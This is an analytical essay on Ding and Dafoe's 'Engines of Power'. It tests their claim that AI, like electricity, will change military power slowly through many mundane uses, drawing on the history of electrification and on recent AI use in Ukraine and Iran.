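# Ding and Dafoe's "Engines of Power": AI as a slow, electricity-like change in military power

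## The article and its central concepts

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue that artificial intelligence (AI) will change military power much as electricity did. They expect its effects to come through many uses, most of them undramatic, and partly through more productive factories. In their view, the largest effects will probably take decades, and armed forces backed by a strong civilian AI industry are likely to gain the most.

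The argument first appeared in June 2021 as a preprint, *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021). Jeffrey Ding was then a doctoral candidate in international relations at the University of Oxford. Allan Dafoe was an associate professor there and directed the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. The *European Journal of International Security* published the revised article online on 7 February 2023. By then Ding was an assistant professor at George Washington University, and Dafoe was head of long-term strategy and governance at the AI laboratory DeepMind.

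Ding and Dafoe apply the economists' concept of a "general purpose technology" to military affairs. They challenge the tendency in research on military innovation, which usually studies one weapon or platform at a time, such as nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers. A systematic review they cite covered sixty cases from 73 books and articles and did not mention electricity. Economists had been working on the concept of general purpose technologies since the 1990s. When Ding and Dafoe searched the journal archive JSTOR for "general purpose technology" in April 2020, 262 of the 365 articles were in economics, and 33 were in political science and international relations combined.

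### What counts as a general-purpose technology

Economists define a general-purpose technology by three criteria. It has great potential for continual improvement, enough to sustain a whole field of research. It is pervasive, and it has strong complementarities with other technologies, meaning that its full benefits arrive only once those technologies change as well. Factory electrification is the usual example. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy by itself. The gains came after manufacturers gave each machine its own motor, which required better machine tools.

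Ding and Dafoe divide pervasiveness into a wide range of uses, meaning that many industries and people use a technology, and a wide variety of uses, meaning that they use it for different jobs. A computer has both range and variety. A screw has only range, because it is used across the economy but always to fasten things together.

The computer also passes the test inside armed forces. It kept improving after it entered military systems, forced structural changes, and was used in battle simulation, logistics and weapons control. Aircraft engines fail the test because a propulsion system has only a few kinds of use, although aircraft keep improving and combine powerfully with other military technologies. Nuclear fission fails for a similar reason. Ding and Dafoe grant that nuclear weapons affected strategy in ways nobody could foresee, but they count the weapons as essentially the only military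 application. This slightly understates fission's uses, since the US Navy decided in 1950 to develop a reactor to drive a submarine, but two applications are still few.

The economist Vernon Ruttan had a different list. His *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006) discusses six general-purpose technologies: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries. He groups them because of their pervasive effect on products and productivity across American industry, which is a looser standard than variety of use.

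In a footnote to the preprint, Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that technologies can be general-purpose to different degrees and that the boundary is "somewhat fuzzy". They argue that the established criteria still allow a scholar to exclude technologies that almost qualify, and note that a survey of published lists of general-purpose technologies found none that included aircraft. The published article does not include this footnote.

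The appeal to published lists is the weaker half of this reply. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey include the airplane in theirs, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. An earlier book by the same three economists is one of the two main sources for Ding and Dafoe's own definition. Bekar and colleagues offer a narrow definition, which requires a technology to have many uses, and a broad one, which requires only that people use it widely across most of the economy. They prefer the broad one, which also covers railways and the three-masted sailing ship, and they accept that there will always be borderline cases.

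The exclusion of aircraft is consistent, but it follows from a choice of definition. A theory about what general-purpose technologies do to armed forces has to fit every member of the class, so on the broad definition it would have to fit the history of air power. AI's status is less open to this dispute, because variety of use is its most obvious feature. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, judges AI likely to be a general-purpose technology in its own right, alongside steam, electricity and computing.

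### How such a technology reaches the armed forces

Ding and Dafoe call the process a general-purpose military transformation. It begins with many direct uses. The computer's ability to process large amounts of data, for example, affects targeting, supply and codebreaking. Its effect on military power depends on the full range of such functions, many of them mundane, though writers on war tend to focus on weapons.

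This breadth makes early forecasts poor. The steam engine pumped water out of mines for its first decades, and only in the nineteenth century did it drive factories, railways and warships. Ding and Dafoe also recall a US Department of Commerce survey from the late 1940s, which estimated that the whole country would need about a hundred mainframe computers.

General-purpose technologies can also increase military power indirectly, by making industry more productive. Most inventions, even very important ones, are too small a part of an economy to change its overall productivity. General-purpose technologies can do so because improvements accumulate across many sectors, and a country with more productive factories can make more and better weapons. Ding and Dafoe see this as one difference between their concept and the older idea of a "revolution in military affairs", a sudden change in how wars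 are fought that usually leaves the industrial base largely unchanged.

To link productivity to fighting, Ding and Dafoe rely on the political scientist Michael Beckley, who examined hundreds of battles and wars from 1898 to 1987 and found that the more economically developed side tended to fight more effectively. Beckley measured effectiveness by the ratio of casualties, so his result concerns how well forces fought, not just how large they were. This is good support for the general idea that an efficient economy makes an efficient army, but it isn't evidence about any particular technology, because Beckley measured development mainly by income per head, which reflects everything that makes a country rich.

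Ding and Dafoe argue that the benefits of a general-purpose technology arrive late because it needs complementary innovations (further inventions or reorganisations that make it useful) and because people have to learn new skills. They treat computers as a typical case, quoting in slightly different words the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (*New York Times Book Review*, 12 July, according to Reed College's *Case of the Day*). The productivity gains appeared later. The delay can also vary between uses of the same technology. Transistors were in computers and hearing aids within about a decade, but telecommunications took much longer to adopt them, although Bell Labs had developed semiconductors largely for the telephone system.

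The computer episode is less clear evidence than this suggests. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed seven explanations for the flat productivity figures Solow had noticed, and only one of them was a long lag like electricity's. Computers might have been too small a share of the capital stock to matter. Statisticians measured output badly in the industries that used computers most, such as finance and insurance. Or computers might have been less productive than people thought. To the extent that any of these explanations is right, the flat figures of the 1980s are weaker evidence of slow adaptation.

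Economic theory does not guarantee a delay either. According to Bekar and colleagues, a slump followed by a surge was inevitable only in the early formal models, which their builders had designed to produce that result. Lasers are a general-purpose technology by the three economists' criteria, with uses from astronomy to shops and hospitals, yet they caused no great upheaval because they fitted into the existing economy. The length of the delay seems to depend on how much reorganisation a technology requires, which varies. Kishtainy notes that steam did little for British productivity until after 1830, whereas computing raised productivity considerably faster.

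### Why a strong civilian industry should matter

Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology favours militaries that can draw on a robust industrial base in it, which the preprint calls the "industrial dependency hypothesis". A civilian economy has far more uses for such a technology than an army does, so civilian firms lead its development, even where military funding supported it early on. To benefit fully, an armed force has to get its engineers, equipment and infrastructure from the civilian economy, and must often accept commercial technical standards as well.

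Earlier scholars had explained the adoption of new weapons by factors such as a service's culture, its budget or the tactical problem it faced. Ding and Dafoe do not reject those explanations, but argue that each accounts for one innovation at a time. A navy may welcome searchlights and resist the radio, but a shortage of electrical engineers hampers its use of both, along with all other electrical equipment. For the same reason, Ding and Dafoe do not count buying a single dynamo as adopting electricity.

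General wealth is not enough on this view, because rich countries differ a good deal in how widely they adopt a given technology. Ding and Dafoe calculate that between 2000 and 2005, decades after the first personal computers, the United States had nearly twice as many computers per head as Japan. In the preprint, they attribute part of the American advantage to universities that adjusted well to the demand for computing skills. They suggest that a broad supply of competent engineers matters more than a few brilliant ones.

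Ding and Dafoe predict that such a technology will reinforce the existing military order if the countries with strong armed forces also have strong civilian industries in it. By the same logic, it could help a challenger whose industry was ahead. They disagree with scholars who expect civilian technologies to spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armed forces.

### Is an army like an economy?

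The argument of "Engines of Power" depends on an analogy between military effectiveness and economic productivity. Military effectiveness here means how efficiently armed forces turn resources into fighting power, so it is a ratio, like productivity. Ding and Dafoe compare military branches to industries and divisions to firms, and they expect a technology to spread through an army or navy roughly as it spreads through an economy.

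Ding and Dafoe concede that the fit between economies and militaries is imperfect. Firms compete in a market, while military units get most of their money from one budget and, at least nominally, share a mission. An innovation's effect is also much harder to measure in an armed force than in an economy.

A military's single budget and shared mission probably weaken the comparison with a civilian economy only a little. They affect the speed of adoption, but it is hard to say whether they raise or lower it. A high command can order every ship to carry a radio, and no economy works that way. But an old-fashioned regiment may face no test comparable to the competition that takes business from an old-fashioned factory until there is a war, and a service that dislikes a new technology can hold out for years. Both settings still require retraining people and redesigning organisations, which is a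 fair reason to expect some lag in military adoption, but a poor reason to expect it to be as long as the civilian one.

Economists could see a delay because they had productivity figures that stayed disappointing for years and then improved. Nobody has such figures for fighting power, so Ding and Dafoe rely on the dates when an armed force first introduced an application, when it first used it in war, and when the application became standard. Those dates show how far a technology has spread, but not how much better anyone fought because of it.

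Economies and armies also differ in a way that Ding and Dafoe do not list. Productivity gains add up across an economy, so a small industry that doubles its efficiency raises the national total only a little. War is a contest with an opponent, and a single advantage, such as learning to read the other side's messages, may matter a great deal long before the rest of a country's forces have modernised. Ding and Dafoe's theory can accommodate such cases, since it concerns the accumulated effect of all the applications together. But the balance of power may shift at a different time from when that effect peaks, and defence ministries worry about when the balance shifts. The claim about delay therefore depends on the analogy between armies and economies more than any other part of the theory does. The industrial route hardly needs the analogy, because better factories produce more weapons whether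 or not armies resemble economies.

Ding and Dafoe treat AI throughout as something that people and organisations use. They note that autonomy distinguishes some AI systems from electricity, and that lessons from the late nineteenth century apply only if military competition today is sufficiently similar to competition then. The article does not model artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, so it leaves open whether AGI could itself supply the complementary innovations whose slow arrival causes the delay. Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with the submarine, which navies adopted in the same period, but not with nuclear weapons, and they mention fission as an example of a technology with few applications.

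## The evidence from electricity, radio and submarines

Ding and Dafoe test their theory on one case, the way armed forces adopted electricity between the mid-1800s and the end of the First World War. They chose electricity because nearly everyone who accepts the idea of general-purpose technologies counts it as one, and because people often compare AI with it. If their theory is right, electricity should have reached armed forces through many different uses, made arms factories more productive, and taken decades to have its full effect. Countries with strong electrical industries should also have electrified their forces better.

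The submarine is the comparison case. Navies adopted it in the same period and it changed war at sea, but it had few military uses and almost no civilian ones. If a country did badly with electricity but well with submarines, general poverty or conservative officers would be a weak explanation for the failure, because either should have held back submarines too.

Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case and call their article a "building block". Another limit is that most of their evidence comes from before electricity had finished spreading through the military. By their account, it reached a wide range of military uses only by the Second World War.

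### Death rays and telephones

Many people who wrote about electricity in the late nineteenth century expected a war-winning weapon. In 1889 one publication predicted engines that would deliver electric shocks "of infinite variety" on the battlefield. In 1911 the magazine *Technical World* imagined the wars of 1950, in which invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores without warning. In the 1930s, according to Ding and Dafoe's preprint, Britain's Air Ministry heard rumours of a German death ray and asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to investigate. He thought such a ray unlikely and worked instead on detecting aircraft by radio, which became radar.

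The actual uses were more ordinary. French troops used searchlights to reveal the Prussian army besieging Paris in 1870–71, and in 1898 the forts of New York harbour got dynamos to power their searchlights. The US government bought 1,300 telephone sets for military use in 1905. On the dreadnought, then a new type of battleship, electrical range-finders and communications let a central station direct all the heavy guns together, whereas the guns of older battleships had operated independently.

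Experts could be as wrong as journalists. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 electrical and mechanical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". That same year, Russian operators jammed the radios of Japanese battleships.

All this is good evidence that electricity had many military uses and that few people foresaw them, but weaker evidence that the small uses had a large combined effect. Arthur Hezlet, a British admiral and historian on whom Ding and Dafoe rely heavily, classed electric lighting and the electric firing of guns as "minor uses" that improved only a little on the alternatives. Ding and Dafoe reply that the effect comes from accumulating such improvements, but nobody has measured the total.

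Ding and Dafoe also open and close the article with the remark that electricity was one of the three great influences on twentieth-century naval warfare, alongside aircraft and submarines. The preprint gives the original version, in which Sir Henry Tizard, who chaired Britain's Defence Research Policy Committee, named "the discovery of electromagnetic waves" rather than electricity. That phrase covers radio and radar but not searchlights or electric motors, so on Tizard's view one group of uses may have accounted for most of electricity's influence.

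### Why factories gained late

The economic side of the case is better documented. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes how a central engine in a steam-powered factory turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and the whole system turned all day even if only a few machines were working. The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, an arrangement called group drive. They could remove the shafts altogether only when they adopted unit drive, which put a motor on every machine.

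The energy savings hardly mattered, because power usually made up 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs. Factory layout mattered much more. Without shafts, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, and move a machine without disturbing the others. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers and found that output often rose by 20 to 30 percent, and sometimes more, without extra space, machines or workers.

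Ding and Dafoe's preprint puts electric motors' share of horsepower in US manufacturing at just under 5 percent in 1899 and 55 percent by 1919. Yet it also says that American electrification took off only in the 1920s, which seems odd if motors already supplied more than half the power. The explanation is probably that the horsepower figures count every motor, including those that still turned shafts to drive groups of machines. According to Devine, this system, called group drive, remained a major one through the First World War and still had defenders in 1926. Most of the productivity growth came after motors had spread. Manufacturing output per hour worked grew by 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and 3.1 percent a year afterwards, with a rise of 72 percent between 1919 and 1929.

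Electric motors supplied about 39 percent of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1914, according to figures Atack and Bateman compiled in *Power in manufacturing*, so the United States fought the First World War before its industry had made its largest gains from electricity. Ding and Dafoe point out that Britain had 154 military aircraft when the war began and was building 30,000 a year by the end. But almost any industrial country that turned its workshops over to aircraft would show a steep rise from so small a base.

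The Second World War fits the theory better. American factories, by then thoroughly electrified, built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined. Ding and Dafoe still do not separate the effect of electricity from that of the rest of the American economy. They quote the energy historian Vaclav Smil on a 46 percent rise in American energy use between 1939 and 1944, but that figure includes coal and oil.

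Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, used records of individual factories in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926 and found that those that electrified increased their output and productivity relative to those that did not. Damron also cites estimates that electricity accounts for between a quarter and a half of the growth in American manufacturing productivity from 1919 to 1929. That is a large share for one technology, but it leaves at least half to other causes. Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, cites the historian Alfred Chandler on one possible cause, the rise of large firms run by salaried managers.

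In a 2014 comparison of Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States, Ristuccia and Solomou questioned whether electrification brought the productivity benefits that others attribute to it. Ding and Dafoe mention this challenge in the preprint but counter it with later research on patents that suggests a general boost. In the published article, they call the productivity surge "well documented" and leave out the dispute.

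Most of Damron's reasons for the delay in factories did not apply to navies. Factories with water power were slower to switch than those with steam, probably because their owners had already invested in it. Partnerships and individual owners electrified less often than corporations, which could raise capital more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant helped only within about 30 kilometres. In a navy, the treasury paid for the ships, and each ship carried its own dynamos. If armed forces were slow to electrify, it must have been largely for other reasons.

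### How slow were the armed forces?

Ding and Dafoe trace two electrical innovations, each in one service that adopted it early and one that adopted it late. The table lists the dates.

| Stage | Radio: navy | Radio: air force | Electric gun firing: navy | Electric gun firing: army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying invention | Hertz demonstrates radio waves, 1888 | Hertz demonstrates radio waves, 1888 | Alternating-current induction motor, 1886 | Alternating-current induction motor, 1886 |
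| First military version | British fleet, 1900 | Aircraft sets, 1916–18 | British navy, early 1870s | General Electric's miniguns, 1950s |
| First use in war | Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | First World War, "very ineffective" | First World War | Vietnam War, 1960s |
| Widespread adoption | British "patchy global network", 1914 | German air force, 1938 | Half the British battle fleet, 1914 | 10,000 US miniguns, 1960s |

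On these dates, radio took 26 years to get from Heinrich Hertz's laboratory to a naval network that still had gaps, and 50 years to become standard equipment in an air force. The gun columns are much less convincing. The British navy was firing guns electrically more than a decade before the invention of the induction motor, which supposedly made this possible. Electrical firing needs only a current to ignite the charge, not a motor. The minigun, which uses an electric motor to spin its barrels, is also a very different device from a battleship's heavy gun, so the interval between them is weak evidence of how fast either one spread.

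The air force date is also a problem, because a fully equipped force by 1938 looks fairly quick. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany an air force after the First World War, and the German government announced a new one only in 1935.

The comparison also depends on the event from which each delay is measured. Ding and Dafoe say that submarines, unlike electricity, had only a short delay: the US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913. But the British fleet had radio in 1900 and a patchy network by 1914, which is almost the same interval. Radio seems slower only because its delay is measured from a laboratory experiment. The preprint dates the first electrically propelled submarines to the mid-1880s, and measured from then, submarines took nearly thirty years, slightly longer than naval radio. So for radio at sea,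 at least, the contrast between the two kinds of technology mostly disappears.

The US Navy is a better example of delay. It could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully. As the historian Susan Douglas has shown, senior officers resisted because radio let people on shore give orders to captains, who had been their own masters at sea. The Navy was like the factory owners who bought motors but kept the shafts. The equipment was available, but using it well meant changing who controlled what. But the British had put radio in their fleet by 1900, so the American delay may reflect the culture of one navy more than anything about electricity.

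Military use of electricity kept growing for decades. According to Ding and Dafoe's preprint, a first-class British warship of the 1880s had three dynamos that together supplied about 48 kilowatts. After the Second World War, such ships had generators of 1,000 kilowatts each. The British army formed a corps to maintain its electrical and mechanical equipment in 1942, and by May 1945 the corps had 158,000 officers and men. Radar became important only in the 1940s, although it relied on a property of radio waves that Hertz had discovered in 1888.

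But some individual uses of electricity mattered early. In the preprint, Ding and Dafoe partly credit the telegraph service for the Prussian army's rapid mobilisation and victory in 1870, a year before the date they give for the dynamo. In the First World War, the British tracked German ships and submarines through their radio signals, and Hezlet reports an assessment that this was the most important single factor in defeating the U-boats. British codebreakers also read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany proposed an alliance to Mexico, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war only 17 years after the British fleet first had radio. Ding and Dafoe could argue, perhaps rightly, that electricity's total effect was still to come, but a government in 1917 had good reason to care about the effects it had already had.

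### Electricians and the civilian economy

The evidence that armed forces depended on civilian industry is strongest for the United States. Shortly before the First World War, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40 a month, while civilians with similar skills earned about $100. Fiske complained in 1896 that most men who became proficient in electricity left the navy for colleges and electrical companies. Until 1898 the army preferred direct current for all its projects, even as civilian industry was moving to alternating current. Maintaining separate power systems for its coastal forts became expensive, and the army eventually adopted the commercial standard.

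Ding and Dafoe take this as support for their claim that a strong civilian industry helps the military. It shows that the military depended on civilian industry, but the pay gap could also support the opposite conclusion, because a thriving industry outbids the army for the people it has trained. War can reverse this. During the Spanish-American War in 1898, a vice-president of General Electric formed a volunteer corps of about a thousand engineers. A country without such an industry would have had no such engineers to call on.

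For Britain, Ding and Dafoe use the files of more than 8,000 men who appealed against conscription in Middlesex, a county next to London, between 1916 and 1918. Among the men who argued that they would serve the nation better in their civilian jobs, electrical workers made up a far larger share than workers in chemicals, steel or submarines.

This is weak evidence, because Middlesex does not represent Britain as a whole. According to the National Archives' *How to look for records of... Middlesex military service appeal tribunal 1916-1918*, the government ordered the destruction of most tribunal records after the war. Henderson's (2022) thesis, *Manpower and Military Conscription in Acton, 1916-1918*, explains that appeals on business grounds began at the tribunal nearest the man's workplace, so the files reflect local trades. It devotes a chapter to laundrymen who appealed in Acton, a Middlesex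 district. Middlesex had no coast, so it would have few submarine builders however important submarines were. An electrician's claim that his civilian job was essential is evidence, at most, that the wartime economy needed electricians, not that the army drew on them.

### Russia's telephones and Russia's submarines

Ding and Dafoe's main test compares Britain with Russia. Russia was a first-rank military power before 1914, but its electricity production per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. It had no leading electrical companies and imported critical components such as high-voltage transformers, which it could not replace when the First World War cut off supplies. The Russian military had tried hard to make up for the country's weak electrical industry by sponsoring research, training scientists and subsidising manufacturers. Its electric mines damaged two British ships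 in the Crimean War, and a Japanese delegation came to study them in 1877, but such successes never grew into a general ability to use electricity.

The consequences were severe at Tannenberg in August 1914, where the Germans routed a Russian army and captured about 100,000 men. One of the two main Russian armies there had just 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders. George Back, a former US Army signal officer, and the historian George Thompson attribute the defeat largely to "an almost total lack of signal communication".

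Poor communications clearly hurt the Russians, but it is less clear that a weak electrical industry was the cause. The telephone was an old invention by 1914 and did not require a national power industry. The shortage of telephones and trained cipher clerks could equally have come from a badly run army.

Ding and Dafoe argue that general poverty and military culture probably do not explain Russia's failure with electricity, because Russia did well with submarines despite both. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and they rate its Bars and Morzh classes as equal to the best foreign boats. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships and Russia's Bars boats sank eight in 1916–17. Russian submarines sank or captured another 25 ships in the Black Sea, and in 1912 Russia launched the world's first submarine minelayer.

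Russia's submarines are limited evidence about why its army failed at Tannenberg. They belonged to the navy, which had different officers and traditions. A poor country can also often build 18 good submarines, but general poverty would make it much harder to equip an army of millions with telephones.

Submarines also depended on electricity, since they ran on batteries and electric motors when submerged. Ding and Dafoe concede in footnotes that better batteries let submarines stay under for longer, and that one of the main weaknesses of the Russian boats was their dependence on Germany for diesel-electric engines. This overlap partly helps their argument, because if Russia built good submarines despite its electrical weakness, general backwardness is even less likely to explain its other failures. But it also means that a weak electrical industry did not stop Russia from mastering a demanding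 electrical machine. They answer that a country can manage a few isolated uses of electricity without a broad industrial base. That is plausible, but if every Russian success is treated as isolated and every failure as evidence of a weak base, it is hard to say what could have counted against the theory.

The choice of Britain for the comparison also matters, because Russia lost at Tannenberg to Germany. A comparison with Germany still fits the claim about electricity, since German factories electrified about as quickly as American ones. But German submarines sank thousands of merchant ships, so Russia was far behind Germany in both electricity and submarines, and general backwardness is again a possible explanation.

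Comparing two rich countries would be a better test, especially as Ding and Dafoe claim in the preprint that the industrial base matters even among developed states. Britain and Germany are the obvious pair. Germany had a strong electrical industry, which had supplied the Russian navy with wireless equipment by 1904, yet Britain won the contest in radio intelligence. It won partly through luck and an ally's help, as the Russian navy recovered a German signal book from the wrecked cruiser *Magdeburg* in August 1914 and passed a copy to London.

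## How long AI would take to change military power

Ding and Dafoe use the history of electricity to predict that AI will matter more in communications, decision support, intelligence and logistics than in weapons, and that its largest effects on armed forces may not arrive until around the 2050s. They were responding to writers who, in 2017 and 2018, expected AI to transform military power within ten to twenty years.

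General-purpose technologies usually improve quickly, but Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces can still be slow to adopt them because adoption depends on retraining and reorganisation. In their view, the shorter forecasts are based on the mistaken assumption that fast technical progress leads to fast adoption.

The wars in Ukraine and Iran already provide a rough test of the prediction about weapons. It is too soon to test the predicted date, so its credibility depends on the reasoning behind it and on early signs of how fast armed forces are adopting AI.

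### Weapons and support in Ukraine and Iran

When Ding and Dafoe wrote, much of the debate was about killer robots. American defence writers worried that China would leapfrog the United States with AI-enabled hypersonic missiles, and the Chinese military was looking for "trump card" weapons. Ding and Dafoe expected many smaller improvements to have a greater combined effect than any of these weapons. Their prediction is slightly at odds with their claim that nobody can foresee much about how militaries will use such a new technology.

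The American campaign against Iran in 2026 fits the prediction fairly well. According to Steckler's Carnegie Endowment study, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), the US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. It used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that speeds up finding and processing targets. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that operators could process fewer than 100 targets a day without computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once Maven also included Claude, Anthropic's language model.

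These figures measure speed rather than military effectiveness. Striking 13,000 targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, far below 5,000. Processing a target is different from deciding to bomb it, but the gap suggests that something other than processing speed had become the limit, perhaps aircraft, munitions or commanders' approval. Steckler adds that it was hard to turn the bombing into favourable strategic or operational results.

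Ukraine is a harder case for the prediction, because drones are weapons and have plainly changed the battlefield, but most of them rely little on AI. Russia and Ukraine both build millions of unmanned systems a year, and most are small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Steckler attributes their success to low price, ease of production and manoeuvrability. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Many units now avoid radio jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable, which requires no AI.

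AI has still made some of these weapons much better. With terminal guidance, a drone can continue towards a target the pilot has selected even if the radio link fails. Steckler cites a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, although the strikes remained imprecise. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 per drone.

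So far, Ding and Dafoe seem right that AI would matter a great deal in intelligence and decision support, but it is less clear that it matters more there than in weapons. There is much less public evidence about logistics and communications. Weapons also overlap with the other uses, since Maven helps people choose what to bomb and a guidance module does a navigator's job inside a weapon. Ding and Dafoe expected AI to interact with weapons, as electricity did with naval gunnery. Allowing for this overlap makes their prediction more realistic but also harder to refute.

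### Where the 2050s come from

Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI to breakthroughs in deep learning (the training of large neural networks) in the early 2010s, and they apply electricity's timetable to it. By their account, American electrification took off in the 1920s, four decades after major advances such as the dynamo and the light bulb. A convenient starting point for AI is 2012, when a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the same forty-year gap would put AI's takeoff in 2052.

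Other choices give very different answers. Only the 2050s estimate appears in the article. The other rows of the table use dates or remarks from the article, except for the factor of one half, which is not in it.

| Period in the history of electricity | Lag | Same lag counted from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| About 1880 to the economic take-off, about 1920 | 40 years | 2052 |
| Dynamo of 1866 to the economic take-off, about 1920 | 54 years | 2066 |
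| Dynamo of 1866 to wide military use, about 1941 | 75 years | 2087 |
| Half of the 40-year economic lag | 20 years | 2032 |

The four decades run from about 1880 to the 1920s, although Ding and Dafoe date the first practicable dynamo to 1866. A bigger problem is that the 1920s are when electricity took off in the economy. For armed forces, Ding and Dafoe's endpoint is wide military use, which they place in the Second World War. By that measure the lag was about 75 years, and the same lag would put wide military use of AI in the late 2080s.

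Another of their footnotes suggests an earlier date, because it mentions evidence that large productivity gains now follow a new general-purpose technology sooner than they used to. Ding and Dafoe don't say how much sooner, but halving the lag, as an illustration, would give 2032. That is within the range they reject, which is ten to twenty years from 2017 or 2018, or 2027 to 2038. The disagreement about timing could therefore depend on a factor of two in a lag that economists have observed only a handful of times.

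Ding and Dafoe say only that AI's largest effects on military power "could" take until the 2050s, and they expect smaller effects earlier, so a success like Maven in 2026 does not refute their estimate. But very little that happens before 2040 could refute it, so the estimate is more useful as a reason to doubt confident predictions of rapid change than as a forecast.

### What slows an armed force down

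Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, gives the most detailed recent account of the obstacles. The study is a case study of autonomous drones and draws on Steckler's service and on interviews with people in the US Department of Defense, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. It sorts the obstacles into eight kinds: technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight.

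Some technical barriers are specific to small machines. The best object-detection models perform roughly 30 percent worse on hardware that a drone can carry than in the laboratory. Larger aircraft can carry more computing power and more sensors than cheap, expendable drones can.

The cultural barriers resemble the US Navy's trouble with radio. In 2006 an Army task force in Iraq paired drones with Apache helicopters, and its commander said that mission success rates rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. The Army later assigned an ageing drone, the Shadow, to Apache units, whose pilots treated it as an accessory to the helicopter. The Shadow was slow to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apache could handle. Some units went to war without it, but the Army kept the programme until 2025. Steckler served in a squadron that won an award partly for its commitment to the pairing,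 and blames a culture that rewarded officers for persisting and reporting success.

The Replicator Initiative also fell short despite money and high-level support. The Pentagon launched it in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but by August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Officials involved told Steckler that the individual services controlled the funding and insisted on their usual contracts.

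Militaries can be slow to adopt AI software even when it is ready to install. During the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024, one warship captain put off an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. This is close to what Ding and Dafoe's theory would predict, since the technology was available but training, doctrine and trust were missing.

Steckler concludes that the American military is using more AI but is still far from realizing the technology's transformative potential, and that most of the barriers will be hard to remove quickly in peacetime. Steckler's cases and interviews are good evidence of where delays arise, but they can't show how long the delays will last in total, and Steckler doesn't estimate a date. They also aren't wholly independent support for Ding and Dafoe, because Steckler works at GovAI, the research group that Dafoe founded,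 and builds explicitly on Ding's work on diffusion.

Steckler describes autonomous drones as among the hardest applications and says that software-only tools are simpler to build and scale. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to matter most in support functions, which depend largely on software. If they are right about where AI will matter most, its effects may come sooner than they think.

Ding and Dafoe could answer that software added to old procedures is like an electric motor turning the old factory shafts. Maven is a plausible example, since it lets the military do a familiar job faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy, which Steckler quotes, also says that becoming an "AI-first" force "requires more than integrating AI into existing workflows". The main uncertainty about the 2050s estimate is whether the larger gains depend on redesigning military procedures, and the history of factories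 isn't enough to resolve it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for delay in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish three steps that move at different speeds: the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Even if laboratories make progress very quickly, they argue, the economic effects will probably take decades, especially in fields where dangerous mistakes give organisations good reason to be cautious. They also use the electrification of factories as a precedent, so their argument shares some of its evidence with Ding and Dafoe's. They explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and has its own dynamics, so applying their conclusion to armed forces is the reader's own inference.

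### Reasons to expect a faster change

AI software can often run on computers and networks that armed forces already own, whereas electricity needed power stations, cables and new machines. A supplier can also improve the software without replacing the equipment. According to Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline*, Project Maven's first algorithms, which detected objects in video, went from training to live operations in less than a year. The project had senior sponsors and dedicated funding, which most projects lack. Large-scale use took longer. The Iran campaign came nine years after Maven began in 2017, which is still far less than forty years.

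Access to AI can also spread much faster than the ability to use it well. According to an article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of companies authorised to supply advanced AI on its most secret networks from one to eight, but did not expand its evaluation facilities, workforce or legal capacity to match. Computing power is another constraint. Steckler reports that Ukraine's data centres and other computing resources are already under strain as the country uses more AI for targeting and coordination.

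AI may also be able to produce some of its own complementary innovations, which electricity could not. Ding and Dafoe include a caveat about autonomy but do not work out how this would affect the timetable. Some of the jobs that now slow adoption look suitable for AI. In Ukraine, engineers spend hours adapting AI software to each of many different drones, and in 2024 a US Army project manager complained that the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled. An AI system that writes code and sorts data could shorten both tasks.

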